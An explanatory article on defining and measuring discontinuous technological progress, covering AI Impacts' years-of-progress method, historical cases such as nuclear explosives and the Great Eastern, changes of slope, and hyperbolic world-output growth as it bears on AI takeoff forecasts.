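# Discontinuous technological progress: defining a jump against a prior trend, and what it means for forecasting

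## The question and the basic terms

A technological discontinuity is an advance far beyond what earlier progress in the same field would have led people to expect. The idea matters mostly to forecasters. To predict when a machine will reach a certain speed, or a computer program a certain skill, they usually plot how fast the best examples have improved and extend the line. This works as long as the technology keeps improving roughly as before, but it fails badly if one invention brings several decades' worth of progress at once. The practical question is whether a technology such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could arrive far earlier than past progress suggests, and how one would tell.

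Katja Grace (2015), a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, argued that this question should be answered early because the value of other evidence about AI depends on the answer. A forecaster who expects gradual progress can learn a good deal from how fast AI is improving and how far it is from human-level performance, or from how quickly automation is replacing workers. These indicators are much less useful if progress is going to be abrupt and uneven. Looking for abrupt progress in data requires a definition of "abrupt", which relies on a few other terms.

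### Measures, records and growth

A measure, or metric, is the quantity whose progress someone tracks. One technology can have many measures. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight quantities that a new cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of raw cotton, might change. They include the cotton that one worker gins in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of workers injured. These descriptions are still too loose to produce an actual number, so a researcher also has to decide what counts as evidence, for instance any claim found within a day of searching online.

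Suppose we measure how far a battery-powered aircraft flies on one charge, and pilots have made five serious attempts. The figures below are invented.

| Year | Distance flown (km) | Record to date (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 | 10 |
| 1995 | 20 | 20 |
| 1998 | 14 | 20 |
| 2000 | 40 | 40 |
| 2005 | 80 | 80 |

The last column is a record series, which gives the best value anyone had reached by each date. The 1998 aircraft managed only 14 km, so the record did not change. People who study the frontier of a technology prefer records to averages because a poor machine built in 1998 doesn't change what builders had already shown they could do in 1995. Real data are less exact than the invented figures here. If the sources only place a value between 10 and 12, AI Impacts enters 10, the highest figure it is confident of. If they show only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, it enters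 the improvement at 2015.

Growth is linear when the measure gains the same amount every year. It is exponential when the measure grows by the same factor over every equal stretch of time. The invented record gains 10 km in its first five years, then 20, then 40, so a constant yearly gain does not describe it. It does double every five years, and five years is therefore its doubling time, the time that an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Write x₀ for the starting value, t for the years since the start, r for the yearly gain and D for the doubling time. Then:

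- linear growth: x(t) = x₀ + r·t
- exponential growth: x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/D)

With x₀ = 10 and D = 5, the second formula gives 10, 20, 40 and 80 km for 1990, 1995, 2000 and 2005. A doubling time of five years means growth of about 15% a year.

On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve eventually rises so steeply that the early points all seem to lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic axis gives equal heights to equal ratios, so the distance from 10 to 20 is the same as the distance from 40 to 80, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Taking logarithms of the second formula gives log₂ x = log₂ x₀ + t/D, a line of slope 1/D, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A logarithmic axis also squeezes large gains at the top of the graph, and a reader who skips the labels can mistake a tenfold increase for a modest one.

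Extrapolation means continuing the prior trend, the curve fitted to earlier progress, to a later date. For 2010 the exponential gives 160 km, one more doubling. A straight line from the first record to the last rises 70 km in 15 years, or about 4.7 km a year, and gives about 103 km for 2010. The line fits the middle of the series poorly, since it passes through 57 km in 2000, when the record was 40 km. Most people would therefore prefer the exponential. With only the first two records, they could not have chosen between the two, because a line and an exponential both pass exactly through 10 and 20 km. The curve can also be used to estimate when the record will reach a given value. If the doubling continues, it reaches 640 km in 2020.

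### Comparing a step with an expected step

The word "discontinuity" comes from mathematics, but the mathematical definition doesn't help here because the result depends on how one draws the graph. Roughly, a function is continuous if a small enough change in its input always produces a change in its output as small as one likes. The record distance stays at 20 km for five years, then rises to 40 km on a single day in 2000. Plotted this way, the series is a staircase, which is discontinuous at every new record, however small the improvement. But one can also draw a smooth curve through any finite set of points with different dates, and on that reading no technology has ever had a discontinuity.

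Technological data come in steps because people build particular machines on particular days. What separates an ordinary step from a remarkable one is the step that the prior trend would have led one to expect. Imagine two ways for the invented series to go on. In one, the best aircraft of 2010 flies 170 km. In the other it flies 640 km. The first adds 90 km to the record, more than twice the largest earlier gain, and yet it is almost exactly what the exponential gave, since the expected step was 80 km. The second adds 560 km where the trend gave 80, and puts the record in 2010 where the curve would not have put it until 2020. Only the second is a candidate for a discontinuity. (Against the straight line, with its expected step of about 23 km, even the flight of 170 km would look early, so a good deal hangs on the choice of curve.)

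A working definition of a technological discontinuity is an abrupt advance that takes a measure far above the value extrapolated for that date from its earlier progress. This follows the wording of AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which expresses the size of such an advance in years of progress at the earlier rate.

On this definition, whether an invention such as the steam engine was a discontinuity depends on which measure is used and which earlier years set the trend. Fast progress alone is not enough, because a technology whose record performance has long doubled every year may change the world very quickly while staying on its trend.

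The definition also leaves room for judgment. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that its researchers use judgment to decide how to extrapolate. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) Two careful people with the same data can disagree about whether an advance was a jump because they extrapolate differently. They can make the disagreement definite by each writing down a curve, and others can then check how well each curve fits the earlier points.

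Some advances have too few earlier data points to define a trend. The aircraft of 1995, for example, had only one record before it, and one point doesn't determine a slope. AI Impacts therefore counts an advance as a possible discontinuity only if it has at least two earlier data points.

Measures that start at zero pose a different problem. When a new brand of scooter enters production, the number of its scooters goes from zero to one after no earlier progress, which the definition counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step. AI Impacts treats such cases separately because every measure that starts at zero must have a first step away from it, whereas a break in a series already under way appears to be much rarer. The exclusion is sensible, but it means that a wholly new kind of technology can count as a discontinuity only if it also improves some broader quantity that people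 were already tracking. The first scooter of a new brand might do so by making short journeys faster or cheaper.

### Two uses of the term

Management researchers wrote about technological discontinuities decades before AI forecasters did, and they used the term differently. The standard source is a 1986 paper by Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson. Their definition, as quoted in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005), covers a technical advance so significant that older technologies cannot compete with it, however much their makers enlarge, streamline or redesign them. Tushman and Anderson focused on how such advances affect firms. They called an advance "competence-destroying" if developing and making the product now takes new skills and knowledge, and "competence-enhancing" if it builds on know-how that established firms already have. They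 tested their ideas on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers, according to AcaWiki's short summary of the paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*.

The electronic calculator is an example of the destructive kind. Rothaermel and Hill describe how it devalued the engineering skills of the firms that made electromechanical calculators. It also devalued their service and sales networks, because the new machines were reliable enough not to need servicing and any office-equipment shop could sell them. This harm did not depend on whether calculators became faster or cheaper ahead of trend. A new product can improve at the rate the trend predicts and still ruin the firms that made the old one. Conversely, an unusually ambitious builder might use familiar methods to beat the previous record by an enormous margin without devaluing any firm's skills.

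The two senses overlap. Tushman and Anderson's definition mentions radical improvement in whatever qualities matter to an industry. A doctoral thesis on the machine tool industry, *Technological Discontinuities and Industrial Dynamics* (1996), defines a discontinuity as a substantial change in the competences needed to design and produce a product, and adds that the ratio of price to performance often changes significantly as a result. But neither definition includes a comparison with expected progress. The management literature also had trouble measuring discontinuities as it defined them. Ehrnberg (1995), in *On the Definition and Measurement of Technological Discontinuities*, found "great confusion" over what changes discontinuously, and noted that most researchers who treated technological change as a change in competence did not report how they had measured its degree.

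The forecasting sense defined above comes mainly from AI Impacts. Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014 as an experiment in ranking charitable causes by structured argument. They turned to the risks of AI when they saw how little anyone had researched or documented the relevant considerations. The project was later based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Grace set out the question about abrupt progress in January 2015, and the project published the first version of its page on discontinuities that February. Several people added to the page over the next few years, and it now lists Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo as its primary authors.

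AI Impacts planned to look at other technologies first, reasoning that knowing how often large jumps had happened elsewhere, and in what circumstances, would give researchers a starting expectation for AI that they could adjust using evidence about AI itself. In August 2015, *Introducing research bounties* (Grace, 2015) offered the public about $50 to $500 for a good example of abrupt technological progress. An entry had to take the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B", with sources that would probably need to include a series of figures over time. The ideal example represented more than twenty times the normal annual progress, happened in less than a year, and concerned a broad category, such as a whole class of software rather than one version of one program. The rules were not yet strict, and the project said it would also consider cases that merely seemed discontinuous. *Making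 Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) described the search to readers of *Discover* magazine and explained that a sudden rise of AI might not give societies the time to adapt that a steady one could.

The AI at issue is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term describes an effect on the world, so it leaves open how the systems work, whether they resemble a human mind, and how they arrive. AI could become transformative through a long run of expected improvements or through one advance that no one expected from past trends. AI Impacts argues that if advanced AI comes with a large discontinuity, it is more likely to shift power on a large scale, to come sooner than predicted, and to be disruptive and dangerous. Researchers would then do better to study how to prepare and what warning signs to look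 for than to estimate when present trends will reach human-level ability.

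## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measures jumps in years because units such as metres and tonnes don't apply to all the technologies it compares, which include ships, explosives and chess programs. The size of a jump is the number of years the prior trend would have needed to produce the advance, minus the years that actually passed. Several people contributed cases between 2015 and 2019, using different methods. AI Impacts tried to make the methods consistent in 2019, and the procedure below dates from December of that year.

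### The procedure

Researchers first decide which data points can count as jumps. They exclude points with fewer than two predecessors, points whose value is too ambiguous, and points that are probably preceded by missing data. The excluded points can still help establish the trend for later ones.

A jump can sometimes be estimated from patchy data. The Great Eastern, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but AI Impacts had no long series for ships in general, only one for the largest British warships. Three years before the Great Eastern, the largest ship in the world was about 4% bigger than the largest of those warships. In earlier years, the largest ship was at least as big as the largest warship, so the record for all ships cannot have grown much faster than the record for warships. AI Impacts therefore used the warships' growth rate and got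 a jump of about 400 years. The true figure is unlikely to be much smaller.

For each eligible point, the researchers then decide on the prior trend using only earlier data. They usually choose between a straight line and an exponential, and favor the exponential when the data are unclear. They also choose a baseline window, the range of dates used to calculate the trend. If a measure barely moved from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, they might compare a 1992 advance with a line that starts in 1967.

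Next comes the growth rate. Call the first and last records in the baseline window x₁ and x₂, and their dates t₁ and t₂. The rate is the average between those two points:

- linear: r = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)
- exponential: g = ln(x₂ / x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and g is related to the doubling time D by g = ln 2 / D. If the new record is x₃, at date t₃, the size of the jump is:

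- linear: (x₃ − x₂) / r − (t₃ − t₂)
- exponential: ln(x₃ / x₂) / g − (t₃ − t₂)

In AI Impacts' example of the linear case, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit advance would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. On a graph, this is the horizontal distance between the new point and the extrapolated trend line.

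Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929 the record span grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken about 132 years at the earlier rate. Subtracting the two years that had passed since 1929 gives a jump of about 130 years.

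In the hypothetical example, a battery-powered aircraft flew 640 km in 2010, three doublings above the 2005 record of 80 km. At the earlier rate of one doubling every five years, that progress would have taken 15 years. It took five, so the exponential formula gives a jump of ten years.

### Two consequences of the arithmetic

AI Impacts estimates the rate from only the two end points, whereas many analysts would fit a line to all the points. Suppose a record stood at 100 in 1900, gained five units each decade until 1930, and then jumped from 115 to 160 in 1940. The end points give 1.5 units a year, and a least-squares line gives 1.3. The two rates are close, but the least-squares line predicts about 150 for 1945, which is below the record already set in 1940. A line through the two end points passes through the current record, so its predictions for later years can't fall below that record.

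The drawback is that one unusual end point can distort the rate. In the same series, the 1940 advance of 45 units equals 90 years of progress at the earlier rate of half a unit a year. Subtracting the ten years that had passed makes it an 80-year jump. But the 1940 record then becomes the end of the baseline window and triples the average rate, so another gain of 45 units in 1950 would count as a jump of only 20 years. AI Impacts does not immediately treat a single jump as the start of a faster trend, and generally waits for two in a row.

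Subtracting the elapsed years also means that catching up to the old trend does not count as a jump. Suppose the measure in AI Impacts' example had stayed at 600 for a century and then gone to 800 in a day. The advance would still be 100 years of progress, but 100 years would have passed, so the jump would be zero. This makes sense if the question is whether a technology came earlier than its trend implied. It fits less well with what people would have expected, since after 99 years without progress few people would still have been extrapolating the old trend.

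Subtracting the years since the previous record can greatly change the size of a jump, as the Washington Monument shows. Lincoln Cathedral set a height record of 160 metres in 1311, and the monument beat it in 1884 with 169.3. AI Impacts' series starts with a 5-metre structure in about 10,000 BC, so the average gain up to 1311 was about 1.4 centimetres a year. At that rate, the monument's extra 9.3 metres represent almost 680 years of progress. Subtracting the 573 years between the two records leaves about 106, so AI Impacts lists the monument as a jump of more than a century.

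### The size of the nuclear jump

Nuclear weapons are the best-known candidate for a technological discontinuity. The measure is the relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the factor rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and that one of the first nuclear bombs reached around 4,500 in 1945.

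On an exponential trend, the growth rate is ln(2 / 0.5) / 1,000, or about 0.00139 a year, which means a doubling every 500 years. The new record is 2,250 times the old one, and ln 2,250 is about 7.72. Dividing 7.72 by 0.00139 gives about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the few years since the last record make no visible difference. The bomb's jump equals a little over 11 doublings at 500 years each.

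If the earlier trend is linear, the old rate is 1.5 units per thousand years. The advance is 4,498 units, so the jump equals about 3 million years of progress at that rate.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses an exponential trend and puts the jump at around 7,000 years, rather than 5,600, because its baseline is different. The fuller data run from gunpowder, with a factor of 0.5 in the year 800, to hexanitrobenzene, a chemical explosive with a factor of 1.85 in 1942. The factor therefore grew 3.7-fold in 1,142 years rather than fourfold in 1,000, and at that slower rate the jump is about 6,800 years.

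The researchers left out many explosives invented between those two dates. Because they averaged progress between the end points, this affects the result only if the missing explosives would have led them to choose another trend. They thought this unlikely, because early explosives all have factors of roughly 1 to 3. They also got more than 3,000 years with a linear trend and with an exponential trend that excluded the gunpowder point. If anything, the bomb's effectiveness figure is slightly too low, because its mass includes the whole device, while the figures for chemical explosives cover only the explosive material. The result applies to energy per kilogram, and AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar.

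The linear figures are even stranger for later weapons. By 1960, the best explosive was 5 million times as potent as TNT (Grace, 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). The rise from 4,500 to 5 million times would have taken about another 5,000 years at the old exponential rate, and 3.3 billion years at the old linear rate.

### Thresholds and the word "robust"

AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth between 10 and 100 years of earlier progress and large if it is worth at least 100. Both count as substantial discontinuities. The thresholds are round numbers, and a nine-year jump is not a different kind of event from an eleven-year one.

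A large jump isn't necessarily remarkable, because the earlier trend may have been too uncertain to predict much. One of AI Impacts' series counts the books produced in Western Europe over the preceding century, with data points 50 or 100 years apart. With such sparse and noisy data, a value 100 years ahead of the best-guess curve is not very surprising. A robust discontinuity is a jump that a researcher judges to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. In her 2020 account, Grace explains that she made these judgments herself and that a jump must be larger to fall clearly outside an ambiguous trend.

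The size of a jump therefore doesn't determine whether it is robust. Argon flashes, very bright light sources of the 1940s, were about 1,000 years ahead of the trend in light intensity, but the earlier data were sparse and Grace did not count the jump as robust. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, was only 19 years ahead when it set an airspeed record in 1956, but that jump counts as robust because it followed a long and fairly regular series of records.

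Two advances in the same series can be labelled differently, as the pyramids show. The record height for a structure took thousands of years to rise from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres in about 2650 BC. Grace judged this jump robust. The next record, the Meidum pyramid, is also more than a century ahead by the formula, but she did not count it because it was unclear what trend to expect after Djoser.

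AI Impacts decides whether a jump is robust by a judgment it calls subjective. It runs no statistical test of how probable the new point was, and another researcher could draw the line elsewhere. It publishes its judgment for each jump so that readers can look at the data and disagree. The label is still useful. For example, the Washington Monument is a large jump according to the formula, but it is not labeled robust because structures had made no steady progress for it to depart from.

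### Problems with years as a unit

The monument illustrates a general problem with both formulas. They divide by the earlier rate, so when that rate is close to zero, even a trivial improvement becomes a jump of centuries. When the rate is exactly zero, the linear formula divides by zero, so the first scooter of a new brand counts as infinitely many years of progress. In that case the exponential formula fails before it reaches the division by the rate, because it first divides the new value by an old value of zero.

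Fast fields have the opposite problem. If a trend doubles every D years, a jump of S years puts the new value at 2^(S/D) times the trend's value for that date. The table shows the multiple needed to reach each threshold.

| Doubling time of the prior trend | Multiple of the expected value for a 10-year jump | Multiple for a 100-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 1.014 | 1.15 |
| 50 years | 1.15 | 4 |
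| 5 years | 4 | about 1 million |
| 1 year | about 1,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 4 months | about 1 billion | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

The first row is close to the trend in chemical explosives. An explosive just 1.4% better than that trend implied would have been a moderate discontinuity. In a field where performance doubles every four months, ten years is 30 doublings, so an advance would have to beat the trend about a billionfold to count as one, which almost nothing could do. An advance in such a field could be a thousand times better than anyone expected and still come only about three years and four months early.

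The record for slowing light rose by a larger multiple than in the nuclear case, but the jump was smaller in years of earlier progress. A material's group index is the number of times slower a pulse of light travels through it than through empty space. In 1999 the highest recorded group index rose from about 3,000 to 17.6 million, or nearly 6,000-fold. Earlier records had been doubling about every three and a quarter years, so AI Impacts puts the jump at only 37 years, compared with around 7,000 years for the nuclear jump.

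Some measures have a floor that makes the threshold impossible to reach. In the annual ImageNet competition, researchers build programs that label pictures. Every team mislabelled at least 25% of the pictures in 2010 and 2011. In 2012 a program called AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%, while the other teams again got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* nevertheless reports no jump of more than ten years, whether one uses the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. To see how a floor can matter, suppose that the best error rate stood at 25% and had been falling by 2.5 percentage points a year. The trend would reach zero in ten years, so even a perfect program the following year would be only nine years early. (Two years of data are also a very short baseline.)

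Finding no ten-year jump in a fast field is weak evidence that progress there is smooth, because it rules out only very large departures from the trend. The same finding in a slow field rules out even quite small ones.

Measuring in years still has two advantages. Years are what matter to people who have to prepare, since a technology that arrives ten years early leaves them ten fewer years to write rules or train people. And when the trend is exponential, the result is the same however the property is expressed. A telescope mirror that is twice as wide has four times the area, but area also doubles in half the time that width does, so both measures give the same number of years.

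### Other units

The simplest alternative is to divide the new value by the old record. This ratio doesn't use a trend, so slow earlier progress can't inflate it, but it also can't distinguish a jump from fast growth that stays on trend. Dividing by the extrapolated value instead fixes this, but again requires choosing a curve.

One can also divide the jump's size in years by the length of the baseline window, to compare the jump with how long people had been making the earlier progress. A result of 1 means that the advance came as many years early as the baseline covers.

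| Advance | Multiple of old record | Size in years | Baseline window in years | Size divided by window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives, 1945 | about 2,400 | about 7,000 | 1,142 | 6 |
| Great Eastern, 1858 | 5 to 6 | about 400 | 218 | 2 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 1.9 | about 130 | 103 | 1.3 |
| Slow light, 1999 | about 5,900 | 37 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 1.4 | 19 | 52 | 0.4 |
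| Washington Monument, 1884 | 1.06 | about 106 | 11,311 | 0.01 |

The ranking of the jumps depends on the unit. Slow light ranks first as a multiple of the old record and fifth in years. The Washington Monument is well ahead of the Fairey Delta 2 in years and far behind it in the last column, which fits the judgment that only the jet made a robust jump. However, a short baseline makes a jump look bigger in the last column. The slow-light record had only a few earlier data points, and Grace did not count that jump as robust even though its ratio is close to the bridge's.

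None of these units accounts for how far a series normally strays from its trend. An advance 20% above the trend is remarkable if earlier records stayed within 2% of it, but not if they often missed by 30%. A unit based on forecast errors would divide the new deviation by the typical size of earlier deviations, which would quantify part of what the "robust" label leaves to a researcher's judgment. But it would need enough earlier records to establish the typical deviation, and many historical series have only a handful.

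## Jumps, changes of slope and fast smooth growth

Writers on technology use "discontinuous" for at least four things. A measure can jump to a higher level. Its slope can change, so that progress is faster from then on. It can grow very steeply while staying on a single curve. Or the whole development can take little calendar time. Only the jump fits AI Impacts' definition, but people often confuse it with the others, and a jump and a change of slope can be hard to tell apart even with good data.

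In this invented example, the aircraft record doubled every five years and stood at 80 km in 2005. The table shows two ways it could depart from that trend.

| Year | Old trend (km) | Jump in level (km) | Change of slope (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2010 | 160 | 640 | 320 |
| 2015 | 320 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| 2020 | 640 | 2,560 | 5,120 |

With the jump, one aircraft flies 640 km in 2010, and the record then goes back to doubling every five years. With the change of slope, no single aircraft stands out, but the record doubles every two and a half years from 2005. Both records reach 1,280 km in 2015, so a forecaster who saw only that year's figure couldn't tell which had happened. By 2020, the record with the change of slope is twice the record with the jump. The jump keeps the record ten years ahead of the old trend, while the change of slope puts it five years ahead in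 2010, ten in 2015 and fifteen in 2020.

Steep growth still follows the trend if one formula fits both the old data and the new, even when the percentage growth rate is rising.

The calendar time between two levels of the measure depends on the speed of the field as well as on any break from the trend. If performance doubles every 500 years, a tenfold improvement takes more than 1,500 years even when an advance comes 100 years early. If performance doubles every month, it rises a thousandfold in ten months while staying on trend. A government that needs three years to pass a law would struggle to keep up with the second field but not the first.

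### Equations for a break

Economists have long had to deal with breaks in the growth of national output, and they write them as equations. Let y be the measure, or its logarithm if the trend is exponential, and let T be the date of the break. Before T, the trend is y = a + b·t. After T, it takes one of these forms:

- change of level: y = a + b·t + c
- change of slope: y = a + b·t + d·(t − T)
- both: y = a + b·t + c + d·(t − T)

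Here c is the height of the jump, and d is the amount that the break adds to each year's gain. Dividing either by the old yearly gain, b, converts it into years of earlier progress. A change of level puts the measure permanently c/b years ahead of the old trend, while a change of slope produces a lead of d·(t − T)/b years, which grows from zero at the break.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, used such breaks to study whether shocks to an economy fade or last. He allowed a change of level at the 1929 crash in a well-known collection of macroeconomic series, and a change of slope after 1973 in postwar output. Standard tests cannot distinguish a series that fluctuates around a broken trend from one in which every shock is permanent. Once Perron allowed for a single break, most of the series turned out to fluctuate around a trend after all.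 A forecaster who overlooks one break may therefore conclude that a fairly orderly series is unpredictable. (Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, dispute an assumption Perron made about the two events, and choosing the date of a break is a problem in itself.)

### Records that changed slope

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature known rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911, when superconductors were discovered, to 35 kelvin in 1986, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBa2Cu3O7 raised the record to 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts this jump at 140 years of progress at the earlier rate and reports that progress sped up to 5.7 kelvin a year.

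That makes it a change of both level and slope. The later average overstates the new slope, though, because it starts from the 35 kelvin of 1986 and so includes the jump. The data run to 2015, which implies a total gain of about 165 kelvin. According to Grace, the record had reached about 125 kelvin by 1988. So about 90 kelvin came in the first two years, and the other 75 came over the next 27 years, at nearly 3 kelvin a year. That is still about seven times the old rate.

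Airspeed records show the same overlap. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* reports that they rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the last record before the Fairey Delta 2, and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. The jet's record was a jump of roughly 300 mph, equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. Without that jump, the later average would be around 100 mph a year, or six times the earlier rate rather than eight.

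The land speed record comes closer to a pure change of slope. Cars that drove their own wheels held it until 1963, when the first turbojet vehicle appeared. That vehicle was not far ahead of the trend, and the faster growth began only with the second jet vehicle, in 1964. From then until the end of 1965, the record rose at 164 mph a year, compared with 1.8 mph a year just before. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no jump of more than ten years against a straight line through the whole history, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years when several lines are used instead. Grace explains that the new records came so close together that none was far from average progress. It is doubtful that the change lasted, because the faster rate covers less than two years and the series contains several other marked changes.

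A record of the best performance to date can change slope without a jump when a fast-improving technology overtakes a slower one. The record shows only the better of the two, so the newer technology's progress doesn't appear until it catches up, and the slope then increases. Grace suggests this may have happened with rockets, whose maximum altitude could have risen steadily until it passed that of everything else. Someone who plotted rockets separately could have predicted the change in slope.

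### What tends to follow a jump

Grace counted how often sharp changes in the pace of progress coincided with jumps. Of AI Impacts' 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts found jumps of ten years or more in 20 trends, so sharp changes coincided with jumps in 14 of these 20, and at most one of the other 18 trends had a sharp change.

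If this relationship is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is likely, and a forecaster should not simply extend the old slope from the new level. For superconductors, extending it from 93 kelvin in 1987 would have predicted about 104 kelvin for 2015, but another ceramic reached 105 kelvin before the end of 1987. The growth after the jump mattered even more for light intensity. Before the argon flashes of 1943, intensity was growing by around half a percent a year, but over the next 65 years it grew by an average of 90% a year, doubling about every 13 months.

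Other jumps led to long pauses. After the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. By many measures, it apparently took 40 years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern. In such cases the old trend may eventually catch up with the jump, and a forecaster who expected fast progress to follow would be badly wrong.

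Grace calls the link "a quick observation" that needs checking before anyone relies on it, and adds in a note that she had not measured it carefully. She also counted trends rather than jumps, while someone who has just seen a jump wants to know what share of jumps come with a faster rate. The 38 trends contain 88 jumps, and her count shows only that at least 14 of these coincided with a change of pace. The true share may be much higher.

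A change of slope alone can also produce an apparent jump in the arithmetic. Suppose progress becomes k times as fast, and the next record comes t years after the last. The new record is then ahead of the last by k·t years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the t years that passed leaves (k − 1)·t years, which the formula counts as a jump even if progress was steady between the two records. The table shows the gap between records that would make each change of slope look like a ten-year jump.

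| Record | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio | Gap that gives a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 | 9 months |
| Airspeed | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 | 17 months |
| Land speed | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 | 6 weeks |
| Books produced in the previous century | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | 2.4 | 7 years |

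The clearest case is European book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 to 43 years shortly after the invention of the printing press. Since the data points are 50 or 100 years apart, that change alone would produce apparent jumps of about 70 or 140 years. Sparse data may explain part of Grace's association in this way, but they cannot explain why YBa2Cu3O7 beat the record by 58 kelvin within a year.

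A jump and a change of slope can also have a common cause. Until 1919, ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Aeroplanes were improving faster than ships, but they could not yet fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross non-stop. The first one that could averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Because aeroplanes had overtaken ships in speed well before they could cross the Atlantic, the record jumped with that flight and then improved at the pace of aircraft.

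### World output and the Industrial Revolution

Gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce, is hard to classify because its history can look like either a break or a smooth acceleration. If output took many centuries to double before the Industrial Revolution and decades afterwards, no single exponential fits both periods, and the Industrial Revolution is a large change of slope.

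Hyperbolic growth has no constant doubling time. Its growth rate rises with the level reached, as in the equation

dx/dt = s·x^(1+B)

where s and B are positive constants. Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, s·x^B, which goes up as x does. With B equal to zero the curve is an ordinary exponential. With any larger B it goes to infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case, B = 1, the solution is x = 1/(s·(E − t)), where E is that date. Halving the time left until E doubles x, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

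David Roodman has built a model of world output with this property. It is stochastic, meaning that it includes random variation and produces a range of possible futures rather than one line. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, reports that output goes to infinity in 2047 in its median projection. To see what such a curve implies, take the simplest hyperbola with the same end date. Output doubles between 1023 and 1535, again by 1791, again by 1919 and again by 1983. The doublings take 512, 256, 128 and 64 years. An economist in 1535 who fitted an exponential to the last doubling would expect the next one to end in 2047. It would in fact end in 1791, and look like a revolution, although the formula had not changed since 1023. (Roodman's own curve is more complicated than this, and the dates are only an illustration.)

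Kokotajlo reads Roodman's graph as showing that world output in 1700 was still on the trend it had followed since antiquity. He puts the real pick-up in growth at around 1850, later than the usual starting date of 1760 for the Industrial Revolution. Participants in a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* disagreed about whether growth was already unusual by 1700, and whether 0.14% a year, a doubling roughly every 500 years, was high for the time. One of them suspected that they disagreed because one set of figures was for population and the other for output. The same person asked when an observer would notice a new growth mode, and scaled the question down to modern America. If output doubled in 15 years and then in 7, the observer would begin to suspect a change only at the end of the seven-year doubling.

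The economist Robin Hanson instead describes the past as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each much faster than the last. On this view, farming and industry mark changes of slope, and another mode could begin without warning in the current growth rate. A hyperbola gives more warning because growth speeds up gradually before it becomes very fast. Comparing how closely the two descriptions fit the past would not settle which is right, because a sequence of modes, with a separate rate for each mode and a date for each transition, can match the data in more ways than a single curve can.

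A more obvious problem with the hyperbola is that output cannot become infinite, so it must depart from the curve before 2047. Kokotajlo has heard people argue that it already has, since growth has stagnated over the past century or so. A hyperbola can still describe the approach to the Industrial Revolution well, but a good fit up to 1900 would not by itself justify extending the curve to the 2040s.

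### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

AI researchers use the word "takeoff" for the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by calendar time. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. It is often unclear when a takeoff begins or ends.

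Paul Christiano proposed a test that uses world output instead. By this test, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If growth went straight from 3% a year to 100%, takeoff would be fast, even though the slope of output had changed without a jump in its level.

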